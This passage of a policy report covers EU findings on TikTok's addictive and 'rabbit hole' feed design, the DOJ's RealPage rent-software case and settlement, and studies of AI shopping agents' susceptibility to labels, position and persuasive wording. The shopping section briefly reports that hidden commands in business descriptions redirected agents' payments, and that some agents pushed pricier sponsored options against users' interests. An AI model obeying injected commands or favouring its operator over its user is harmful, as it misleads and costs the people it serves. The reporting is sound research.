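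TikTok already offers tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission considers them too easy to dismiss. It says parental controls may not work because parents need time and skill to set them up. The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. A break would make people decide whether to continue, as Netflix does when autoplay is off, but no result from Netflix shows how well this would work for short clips.

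TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July the European Commission issued separate preliminary findings on minors' accounts. It wants the content of minors' "public" accounts to be visible by default only to users the minor has accepted.

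The November case concerns what the feed plays as well as how long it keeps playing. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission alleges that the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends. The Commission says this "rabbit hole effect" can be harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. The videos are legal and within TikTok's rules. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials argue a video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless by itself but damaging after hundreds like it.

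Removing individual videos would therefore not solve the problem. TikTok has what it calls dispersion models, which are meant to prevent runs of similar videos on themes that could become a problem when repeated. The Commission alleges that these don't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops having an effect after a while. If so, the viewer's main way to correct the feed is much weaker than it looks. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as how long they watch.

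In its risk report for 2025, TikTok accepts that repeated exposure may harm wellbeing even when each video follows the rules. It rates the risk remaining after its safety measures as "Medium", partly based on how many videos it removed for breaking its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, argues that these figures can't show whether dispersion, the practice of spacing out similar videos, works, because it applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove. TikTok also doesn't state in the report how much repetition it allows. A better measure would be how often, and for how long, people still see videos on these subjects one after another.

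Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. That group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't show that the feed caused the death. Comparing the control group with other users could show how well the changes worked, but it meant leaving millions of people without a protection that TikTok had already built.

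The Commission's own evidence is hard for outsiders to assess because officials are keeping the test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Officials say they analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites Amnesty International research in which a feed went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. That is evidence of how quickly the feed reacts, but it doesn't measure whether a person's tastes or mental health changed as a result.

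TikTok rejected the November findings too. Dittmer quotes a TikTok representative who called statements by the Commission "fundamentally inaccurate" and said TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a final decision in any of the three cases. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that a fine could come in 2027. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

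In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, relying on what people say they want would give their reflective side more influence over the feed. It would also bring back some of the effort of deciding, and people's answers would go out of date. A feed's designers could reduce these problems by asking people occasionally and using watching time only to choose among videos on the subjects they have asked for.

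The European Commission also proposed a new law, the KIDS Act, in September 2026. It would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform might comply by adding one survey question to a score still based mostly on watching time. Isola expects another planned law, the Digital Fairness Act, to require controls that let consumers turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Dittmer wants feeds to be safe without people having to change their settings, and would make platforms prove that they meet binding design standards. Under current law, the Commission has to show that TikTok's assessments and safeguards fall short, which has already taken more than two and a half years.

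## Rent-setting software that accepts its own recommendations

A landlord can let rent-setting software approve its own recommendations, and tenants pay the resulting rents. This differs from autoplay, where the viewer who stops deciding is the one who loses time.

The best-known case involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents for large American apartment buildings. The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued it under antitrust law in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) reprints the amended complaint, which describes the software in detail. The complaint's claims are allegations. RealPage denies wrongdoing and settled with the department before trial.

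### How the software arrives at a rent

RealPage's newest program, AI Revenue Management, relies on three predictive models, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment. The other two estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves the renewal rent and one after.

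Every night the program uses these models to forecast each building's vacancies and applications. If leasing is ahead of or behind the forecast, the program recommends a different rent. To set the size of the change, it estimates how many leases the building would gain or lose at each price. The recommendation covers a whole floor plan, such as all the one-bedroom apartments of a certain size. Once the landlord has settled on that price, the program calculates a rent for each apartment, adjusting for factors such as the view and how long the apartment has been empty.

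"Guardrails" are rules that alter the result after the models make their predictions. Prosecutors allege that RealPage's guardrails favoured higher rents. The program would not recommend a rent below roughly the lowest that comparable buildings charged, but it could recommend one above the highest. If the building could not fill enough apartments at the permitted rents, a "revenue protection" mode lowered the number of leases the program aimed for.

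Suppose a building has ten empty apartments, and the model predicts that the landlord could let all ten at $1,700 a month, seven at $1,900 or six at $2,000. Letting all ten would bring in the most, at $17,000 a month. But if the cheapest comparable building charges $1,900, the program's floor rules out $1,700. The program then aims for seven leases at $1,900, which bring in $13,300 and leave three apartments empty. A landlord acting alone would earn less by following this advice. It makes more sense if competitors also keep their rents high, because tenants then have fewer cheaper alternatives.

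Two other guardrails favoured increases, according to prosecutors. When a floor plan reached its target occupancy, "sold-out mode" recommended competitors' highest rent, even if some apartments were still empty. The "governor" accepted a new rent that would bring in more revenue than the day before, sometimes capping the rent increase at 5%. If the best available rent would bring in less, the governor recommended the recent average.

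### Auto-accept and the work of saying no

Each morning a property manager could accept a recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. Accepting was quick because the manager could approve many floor plans at once. The Department of Justice alleges that refusing took much longer. The manager had to handle each floor plan separately and write a business reason, even to keep the previous day's rent. RealPage told managers that the reason had to be something the model couldn't account for, such as renovations in the building. If one of RealPage's pricing advisors disagreed with the reason, the dispute went to the manager's boss.

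Managers had to give a reason when they rejected the software's recommendation, but not when they accepted one, even a bad one. These reasons can help a landlord judge whether managers override the software sensibly.

Auto-accept removed the morning decision for any rent change within set limits. The default limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, and landlords could change them or switch the feature off. They could also choose partial acceptance, which would reduce a recommended rise of 5% to 4% if the daily limit was 4%.

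Prosecutors allege that RealPage pushed landlords to use auto-accept. In its guidance, RealPage told staff to confirm that the feature was on when they set up a new customer. Its training material described building enough trust that customers would eventually let auto-accept run with "very wide parameters". If a landlord didn't want the feature, advisors were to suggest switching it on with limits of 0%. It would then accept no changes, but an advisor would only have to persuade the landlord to raise the limits to put it into use.

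RealPage maintains that landlords were always free to refuse its recommendations. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* quotes the company's Dirk Wakeham, who says it helps them make "informed, independent decisions". The complaint's acceptance figures give this argument some support. Landlords accepted fewer than half of the recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 by RealPage's measure, which counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. Prosecutors reply that many of the other rents were also close to the recommendation.

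| Distance from the recommendation | Range if the software recommends $2,000 | Share of final rents |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | $1,980 to $2,020 | 40–50% |
| Within 2.5% | $1,950 to $2,050 | Nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | $1,900 to $2,100 | More than 85% |

The wider bands are weak evidence of influence. A new recommendation will often be close to yesterday's rent, so a manager who ignored the software might still set a rent within 5% of the recommendation on most days. Measuring the influence properly would require knowing what rent the manager would have set without a recommendation. The averages also combine landlords who used auto-accept with those who didn't, so they don't show how many of the accepted rents a person had looked at.

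### Private data, a shared model and fewer overrides

Rent-setting software could raise rents in several ways, and arguments about RealPage often run them together. A simple formula, which comes from neither side in the case, helps to separate them:

average rent = (1 − a) × H + a × S

H is the rent a manager would set alone, S is the rent the software recommends, and a is the share of decisions in which the recommendation takes effect.

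Sharing private data changes S. RealPage collected the rents that tenants paid after discounts, along with information about renewals and future vacancies. Its records covered more than 16 million apartments, including many whose owners didn't use its pricing software. A landlord who knows that competitors will have few vacancies next spring can safely ask for higher rent. The data benefits even a manager who carefully reads every recommendation instead of using auto-accept. Prosecutors say that competitors' data could affect the rents of individual apartments even if a manager overrode every floor plan price.

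A shared pricing model makes S move in similar ways for different landlords. If ten competing buildings use the same model, all ten may hold their rents when demand falls, whereas separate managers might have tried different things and some would have offered a discount. This could happen even if the model used only public data. RealPage's advisors may have added to the effect, since in at least 683 zip codes a single advisor was responsible for buildings managed by different landlords.

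Fewer overrides increase a, the share of the time that the recommendation takes effect. Suppose a manager would charge $2,000 and the software recommends $2,060. If the recommendation takes effect 45% of the time, the average rent is $2,027. If auto-accept raises that share to 90%, the average is $2,054. But if the software recommends $1,960, the same change lowers the average from $1,982 to $1,964. Auto-accept therefore raises rents only where the software recommends more than the manager would have charged.

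Auto-accept can make rents higher or lower than a landlord would choose, and the complaint contains examples of both. In June 2023 a landlord told RealPage that "something in your model is broken" because it wasn't cutting rents by much, despite many vacancies in the busy summer season. Auto-accept would have kept those rents higher than the landlord wanted. At a RealPage customer meeting in May 2021, a participant said the model was too slow for about a third of their buildings, so they were charging more than it recommended. Auto-accept would have lowered those rents.

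RealPage also discouraged the discounts that leasing agents offer to win over hesitant tenants. It advised landlords to eliminate offers such as a free month's rent and to quote the software's price. The share of apartments with such offers fell from about 30% in 2013 to under 15% in 2023, though strong demand for apartments could explain part of the drop.

If rent-setting software raises one building's rent because nearby rents have risen, and the nearby buildings also accept its recommendations automatically, each increase can help justify the next. A manager who cuts the rent to fill an empty apartment interrupts that process. Auto-accept would probably not be an antitrust problem without shared data or a shared model, because landlords are normally allowed to let software set their rents.

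### How much the software added to rents

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim identified which property managers had adopted pricing software and combined this with data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. In buildings that used the software, rents rose more when demand was strong and fell more when it was weak than in other buildings in the same market. This supports RealPage's argument that its software responds to the market in both directions. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favours strong competition enforcement, cites the same study as evidence that, in weak periods, rents fall sooner where many landlords use such software.

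Calder-Wang and Kim then tested whether landlords using the same software behaved as if each were maximising its own profit or as if they were coordinating. Coordination fitted the data better, and they estimated that it added about $25 a month to the average rent of an affected apartment. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a higher average of $70 a month for apartments priced with the software, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. Both studies used economic models to estimate what rents would have been without coordination. Nobody can observe those rents, so both figures depend on how well the models describe competition between landlords.

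Both estimates measure the effect of pricing software as a whole rather than auto-accept alone, so they can't show how much of the increase would have remained if a manager had approved every change. RealPage could find out by switching auto-accept on for a random half of the buildings whose landlords agreed to take part, keeping the data and model the same. Researchers could then compare rents, vacancies and overrides in the two groups, much as the Netflix study did with autoplay.

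### What the settlement requires

The Department of Justice and RealPage proposed their settlement on 24 November 2025. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports that it includes no financial penalty and no admission of wrongdoing. Most of it concerns the software. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) gives RealPage 180 days to make these changes:

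| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Auto-accept | Each landlord must set the limits individually, including the largest rise or cut |
| Refusing a recommendation | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede it, though landlords may keep records of their reasons |
| Governor | The limits on rises and cuts must be equal, and the landlord chooses the percentage |
| Price floor and ceiling | Landlords must be able to let recommendations go as far below the floor as they go above the ceiling |
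| Revenue protection | The program may not lower the number of leases it aims for, except to round it |
| Sold-out mode | The program may use only the building's own information |

RealPage also may not reward landlords for accepting recommended rents, or reward its own staff for getting them to accept.

The requirement for equal limits applies to the governor and to the price floor and ceiling, but it is not part of the rule on auto-accept. A landlord could apparently let rent increases of up to 5% take effect automatically and send every cut to a manager for approval. In its explanation of the settlement, the Department of Justice says that "any limit" on increases and decreases must be symmetrical, which seems broader than the rules.

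The proposed judgment also restricts the data the software can use. When the software calculates a rent, it may generally use only public information and the building owner's own private data. RealPage may still train its models on other landlords' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. There are a few exceptions, such as for buildings too new to have a history of their own. The proposed judgment also treats a landlord's software settings as competitively sensitive information. According to the complaint, a Greystar director told a competitor, Willow Bridge, in 2018 what limits Greystar used for auto-accept and on which days it used the feature.

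A monitor chosen by the government will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the government can extend that term by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

### Objections and the court's decision

The American Antitrust Institute doubts that the settlement will stop landlords' rents from moving together, mainly because the landlords would share a model. Suppose RealPage recommended a 20% increase to every landlord in a city without using any private data. Each landlord could refuse and still feel safe raising rents by 10%, knowing that competitors had probably received similar advice. The right to override wouldn't prevent this, because the recommendation would influence even the landlords who rejected it.

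The Institute also points to gaps in the data rules. Landlords can still enter private information about their competitors into the software themselves, and the software can use it to calculate those landlords' rents. The Institute believes RealPage could train its models on these entries too, but the proposed judgment appears to forbid that.

The Institute also objected to the wording of the ban on using data from "unaffiliated" properties. It worried that RealPage could read the ban as covering only buildings whose owners don't use its pricing software, and so use every customer's private data to set every other customer's rents. The Institute accepted that other parts of the text and the government's own explanation point to a stricter reading, but it wanted the wording fixed.

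Some of the Institute's criticisms are in tension. It argues that RealPage could get around the limits on training data by using recent public information, such as Zillow's local rent figures. It also argues that, if the limits work, they may make the software slower to detect weak demand. The limits, which are meant to protect tenants, could then delay some rent cuts.

The Department of Justice's *Response to Public Comments* (2026) answers eight comments and stands by the settlement. Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026) reports that the department told the court the settlement fully resolved the issues.

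The court has since entered the judgment. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement, and the Department of Justice (2026) referred to the judgment as "entered" in a July court filing. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, had welcomed the government's "willingness to bless the legality" of RealPage's product changes.

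WSOC-TV reported after the judgment's approval that North Carolina's own case was still active. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in separate private lawsuits in Tennessee, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

The government has also pursued the landlords. In July 2026 it proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge could not use another company's software if that software set a rent floor based on competitors' rents or used those rents to limit rent cuts. It also could not use software trained on other landlords' data, even old data. These terms are stricter than RealPage's but apply only to Willow Bridge.

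### If nobody checks the settings again

The settlement's rules on auto-accept require landlords to choose their own limits but not to review them later. If a landlord enters the old defaults of 3% a day and 8% a week and doesn't revisit them, the software could raise a $2,000 rent to $2,160 within a week without anyone's approval. After four such weeks, the rent offered to a new tenant would be about $2,720. Four weeks of 8% cuts would instead lower it to about $1,430. Runs like these are unlikely, but they are possible because the daily and weekly limits don't cap the total change.

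The settlement would still make a difference to this landlord's tenants. The recommendations taking effect each morning would no longer use competitors' private data in the old way, and the guardrails would do less to hold rents up. But the right to override recommendations would make almost no difference, because nobody would be looking at them. RealPage's advisors may still discuss settings with individual landlords. They can't offer landlords a reward for accepting recommended rents, but nothing in the rules on software features clearly stops them from suggesting wide limits.

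Many people keep the setting they first choose, as most households in the Ontario thermostat experiment did. Landlords may check theirs more often, because they have more money at stake and often employ staff to manage rents. They are more likely to notice that the software has set rents too high when apartments stay empty and they lose income. If nearby buildings have all raised their rents too, the apartments still fill and the landlord has no obvious reason to investigate.

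That kind of mistake would affect tenants, but they can't override the software. They can look for somewhere cheaper, although the complaint identifies 595 zip codes, each with at least 1,000 apartments, where five or fewer landlords manage more than half of the apartments.

One remedy would be to limit the total change in rent since a person last approved it. With a limit of 10%, the software in the example would stop at $2,200 in the second week and wait for a manager's approval. Auto-accept could also switch off every six months unless the landlord renewed it, like the periodic choices that Einav and colleagues modelled for subscriptions. Either measure would achieve little if automation bias led managers to approve whatever they saw.

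Even an attentive manager works for the landlord and might decide that the building could charge more. Human decisions are supposed to help competition because landlords who decide separately sometimes undercut one another, but this requires at least some managers to be willing to depart from the software. The monitor could check whether they do, since it can collect RealPage's documents and interview its staff. It could ask how many rents took effect through auto-accept and when each landlord last changed its limits.

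## AI agents that shop and pay for people

A shopping agent should serve the person who pays, unlike rent-setting software, which serves the landlord rather than the tenant. It also starts from that person's request, whereas in predictive shopping the seller has to guess whether they want to buy anything. The agent still has to predict which product the person would have chosen, and it may pay for that product without checking with them first.

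### From request to payment

Most shopping agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When the shopper in the earlier example asks an agent for the best wireless earbuds under $250 that work well with an iPhone, the agent makes a series of smaller decisions before it pays, and the shopper sees few of them.

| Step | What the agent decides | Does the shopper approve it? |
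|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | What "best" means, such as sound quality or battery life | Only if the agent asks |
| Searching | Which shops to visit and which listings to open | Usually not |
| Choosing | Which earbuds to buy or put on a shortlist | Yes, if there is a shortlist |
| Filling the cart | The seller, colour and delivery option | Usually as part of the final approval |
| Paying | Whether to place the order | Often, though permission for routine purchases may come in advance |

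*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes assistance, in which AI recommends products and the shopper chooses, from delegation, in which AI chooses and the shopper only approves the purchase. ChatGPT's shopping research, which produces buying guides, is an example of assistance. Meta's Muse can research a product and buy it with the shopper's approval. Amazon's Buy for Me buys products from other companies at a customer's request, and tens of millions of products are eligible. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can fill carts and make routine purchases automatically. The shopper presumably gives permission for these purchases once, as the owner of a smart shelf does.

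A shopper who gives final approval sees only the product the agent chose, not the ones it passed over or couldn't look at. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers are split on how much to let agents do on their sites, and that Amazon blocks agents from other companies. A shopper might therefore approve earbuds at $240 without learning that Amazon sells them for less.

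### Which purchases suit full delegation

Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose a "delegation spectrum" for deciding how much of a choice to hand over. The amount depends on whether people can state their preferences in advance, as with a flight that is "under \$500, nonstop, arriving before 6pm". It also depends on whether software can check the result. An agent can verify a battery's voltage, but not whether a novel will move its reader. The third factor is how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can reverse it.

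| Decision | Clear preferences | Checkable result | Stakes | Suggested delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Book a nonstop return flight under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Pick a family's health insurance | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Find a sister's birthday gift | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Choose what to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
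| Choose a dress for a summer wedding | Low | Low | Low | Minimal |
| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

These factors fit into the calculation at the start of the report. Clear preferences make the agent more likely to be right, checkable results let people measure how often it is right, and the stakes determine the loss from a mistake.

But the ratings don't fully explain the last column. The film and the dress have identical ratings but different recommendations. Health insurance gets more delegation than a birthday gift, even though the wrong policy could cost a family thousands of dollars. Nobody has tested the proposed spectrum, and it seems to give the stakes less weight than the calculation would. Companies also don't wait for a decision to suit delegation, since autoplay on video feeds already chooses what many people watch.

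The earbuds are an intermediate case because an agent can check their price and compatibility but not their comfort. For such cases, Abdollahpouri and colleagues suggest that the agent make a shortlist and let the person choose.

Guo and colleagues show how a perfectly accurate shortlist could leave someone worse off. In their model, people comparing two products give too much weight to whichever of price or quality stands out. In an invented example, a shopper values a premium blender at $100, a mid-range one at $80 and a basic one at $40. The shop offers the premium blender at $52 and the basic one at $30. The premium blender is worth 2.5 times as much to the shopper but costs only 1.7 times as much, so its quality stands out. The shopper buys it and gains $48.

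An AI assistant then finds the mid-range blender elsewhere for $35, and competition lowers the premium blender's price to $50. The assistant correctly recommends both, with the premium blender first. But the premium blender now costs 43% more than its rival and is worth only 25% more, so its price stands out. The shopper buys the mid-range blender and gains $45, which is $3 less than before and $5 less than the premium blender would have provided. Consumers as a group can still gain from the assistant, because lower prices help other shoppers.

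In the model, an agent that chose for the shopper would have bought the premium blender. This assumes that the agent has exact information about the shopper's preferences and that its choice doesn't depend on how a shop presents its products. Experiments with real AI models suggest that presentation affects their choices a great deal.

### What influences an agent's choice

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online shop called ACES. Each agent saw a page of products and bought one. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels, which let them measure the effect of each feature separately. They modelled the choice by giving every product a score:

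chance of buying a product = e^(its score) / Σ e^(score of each product on the page)

When Claude Sonnet 4 did the shopping, the shop's "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to a product's score. That multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.06, or about 2.9, so a 10% chance of purchase becomes 24.3%. The table gives the same calculation for other changes, and the price row is derived from the study's estimates.

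| Change to a product with a 10% chance of purchase | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A seller with the "Overall Pick" label could charge 92% more without losing sales when the shopper was Claude Sonnet 4, 65% more when it was GPT-4.1 and 138% more when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels were unrelated to the products' qualities. In a real shop they might be related, and people respond to such labels too.

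Favoring a product for its position is harder to justify. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double in price and still be chosen about as often. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the move offset a price increase of only about 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the label, so a shopper can correct some of these tendencies with a clear instruction.

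*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, a system that alters shopping pages before an agent reads them, and uses it to compare agents with people. In more than 80,000 trials, agents based on 17 models compared two similar products and put one in the cart. Some pages included a persuasive message, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people also made 50 choices each. The figures show how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of choosing a product.

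| Shopper | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Persuasive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

Only the message had a statistically clear effect on people, and a sample of 30 is too small to estimate the other effects precisely. A strong response to ratings or price isn't necessarily a mistake. If two kettles have the same rating, buying the cheaper one is usually sensible, and an agent that does so every time may serve its owner better than a person who gets distracted. This reasoning doesn't justify GPT-4.1 Nano's tendency to choose whatever it saw first.

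More worryingly, small gaps in price or rating were often enough to settle an agent's choice, and much larger gaps added little. An agent like that may give up a better product to save 50 cents as readily as to save $20. Agents also handled stated preferences crudely. When Cherep and colleagues told them that the user was on a tight budget, the agents largely ignored everything except price, so a shopper who mentions money in passing may get the cheapest product available.

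### When sellers have agents too

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave both sides agents. In their simulated market, built mostly by Microsoft researchers, customers' agents looked for Mexican food or a contractor, and businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's result was

gain = value × fit − price

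The value was twice the average price of what the customer wanted. Fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. An agent that spent $20 on tacos therefore scored −$20 if the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating its customer had asked for.

When agents saw the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned a longer list. As the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better.

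One reason may be that agents tended to accept the first offer, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Even GPT-4.1, which compared contractors' offers more than most, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. This does harm only when some offers are better than others, because a business that replies quickly can then beat one that charges less. Businesses then also have more reason to invest in faster replies than in better products.

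A business's position in the search results had little effect on GPT-4.1's choices in this market, but position had a large effect in ACES. The market test used three identical businesses, while the ACES page had more products, and they differed. A bias measured in one shop may therefore not predict how the agent behaves in another.

Some businesses also tried to cheat by inventing awards, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding commands to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, but the hidden commands often redirected every payment made by GPT-4o and two smaller models.

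### Newer models

Newer models are better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but they still have these tendencies. In later work, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues ran ACES with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The shop's endorsement still helped a product, a sponsored label still hurt it, and the effect of position still differed between models. A model update can also shift sales sharply from one product to another, so an agent that a shopper has learned to trust may choose differently the next month.

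Tests of models released in 2026 point the same way, though they measure different things:

- *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had agents choose between software tools. Filling a description with praise raised its share of choices by 43 percentage points with GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the listing with more sales talk 68% of the time. Across the models tested, adding made-up statistics and endorsements to the praise made almost no further difference.
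- *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) examined whether agents favour products because of where they come from. GPT-5.6 Luna favoured or disfavoured 44 of 106 sources in shopping tasks, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 15 of 77.
- *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an existing belief, outside shopping. The effect was 42 points in GPT-5.6 Sol and undetectable in Claude Opus 5.

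Differences between models matter as much as the averages, because two people who give the same instruction to different agents may get different products for reasons neither can see.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measure in money how much a seller's wording influences a shopping agent. They added a claim such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase is what the claim is worth to the seller. Six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but their worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or from about $3 to $43 on a $200 pair of headphones. The study tested mostly older models, including GPT-4o, but anyone can repeat the method on a newer one.

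AI agents failed nearly half the time in a test by the payments company Visa, as Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*. Gemini and Muse did best. In a simulated shop at McGill University, agents missed the lowest unit price more often when their instructions were vague and looking at product details carried a cost (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*). Reading product pages also takes real agents time and computing power.

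### Who the agent works for

In ACES, a "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to buy a product, but a study by Princeton and the University of Washington seems to find the opposite. In that study, 15 of the 23 models tested favoured a more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026).

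The results probably differed because of whose instructions the agents had. In ACES, the agent acted for a shopper and came across an advertisement. In the flight study, the user's interests conflicted with those of the platform running the agent. A model can discount other companies' advertising and still promote its own operator's.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research that compares agents supplied by a shop or platform to rented bowling shoes. These agents are convenient and suit the place where they are used, but the customer doesn't own them, and the owner has a reason to design them in its own favour. The designer of a "bring-your-own" agent, the kind that Amazon blocks, has less reason to favour the shop.

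Keeping the final decision with the shopper helps less if the agent argues for one option. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the answers in which it recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. ChatGPT has not used the products it recommends, but "I'd buy this one" sounds like advice from a friend who has tried the product.

### When agents choose films and books

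An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still change what people get. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) measured how unpopular people's chosen items were with everyone else (distinctiveness) and how varied each person's own choices were (diversity).

Their first study used the Facebook histories of 1,000 Americans. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a person already followed. A generic agent was given no information about the person, while a personalised one was given their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. For comparison, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random. This baseline reflects the person's tastes but doesn't record which page they would have preferred.

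In the second study, which made a more direct comparison, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. Agents then chose the same number from the same lists, and the personalised agent had a summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. For "variety of appeal", the first study compared the personalities of the pages' followers, and the second compared the items themselves.

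| Agent | Distinctiveness | Variety of topics | Variety of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, Facebook study | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Personalised, Facebook study | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Generic, films, books and podcasts | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalised, films, books and podcasts | +0.74 | No clear difference | −0.18 |

The generic agent in the second study mostly chose popular titles, but across a range of genres. The personalised agent chose titles that were less popular than those people had chosen for themselves, and more similar to one another. In the Facebook study, personalisation reduced the loss of distinctiveness but did not eliminate it.

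A simple example shows why a personalised agent might narrow someone's choices. Suppose a reader picks crime novels 60% of the time, memoirs 25% and science fiction 15%. An agent that wants to predict each book correctly should choose crime every time, and it will be right 60% of the time. If it instead mixed the genres in the reader's own proportions, it would be right only 44.5% of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²). The first agent makes better predictions, but the reader never gets a memoir. Matz and colleagues measured variety of topics with normalised entropy:

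H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

Here pᵢ is the share of choices in category i, and k is the number of categories. H is 1 when the choices are evenly spread and 0 when they all fall in one category. The reader scores 0.85, and the agent that always picks crime scores 0. Personalisation exaggerates the reader's main taste, which makes the reader's list differ from other people's because few people read only crime.

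The agent also narrowed choices more when it picked items one at a time than when it picked the whole set together, and when it knew the person's previous choices of films or books rather than their general interests. Possible remedies are to have agents choose in batches or to let users set how adventurous the choices should be.

Losing distinctive choices matters less for printer paper than for films, books and clothes, where the delegation spectrum leaves most of the decision to people anyway. But even for household goods, new brands could find it harder to win customers if thousands of agents favour the same few products.

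### How many people let an agent pay

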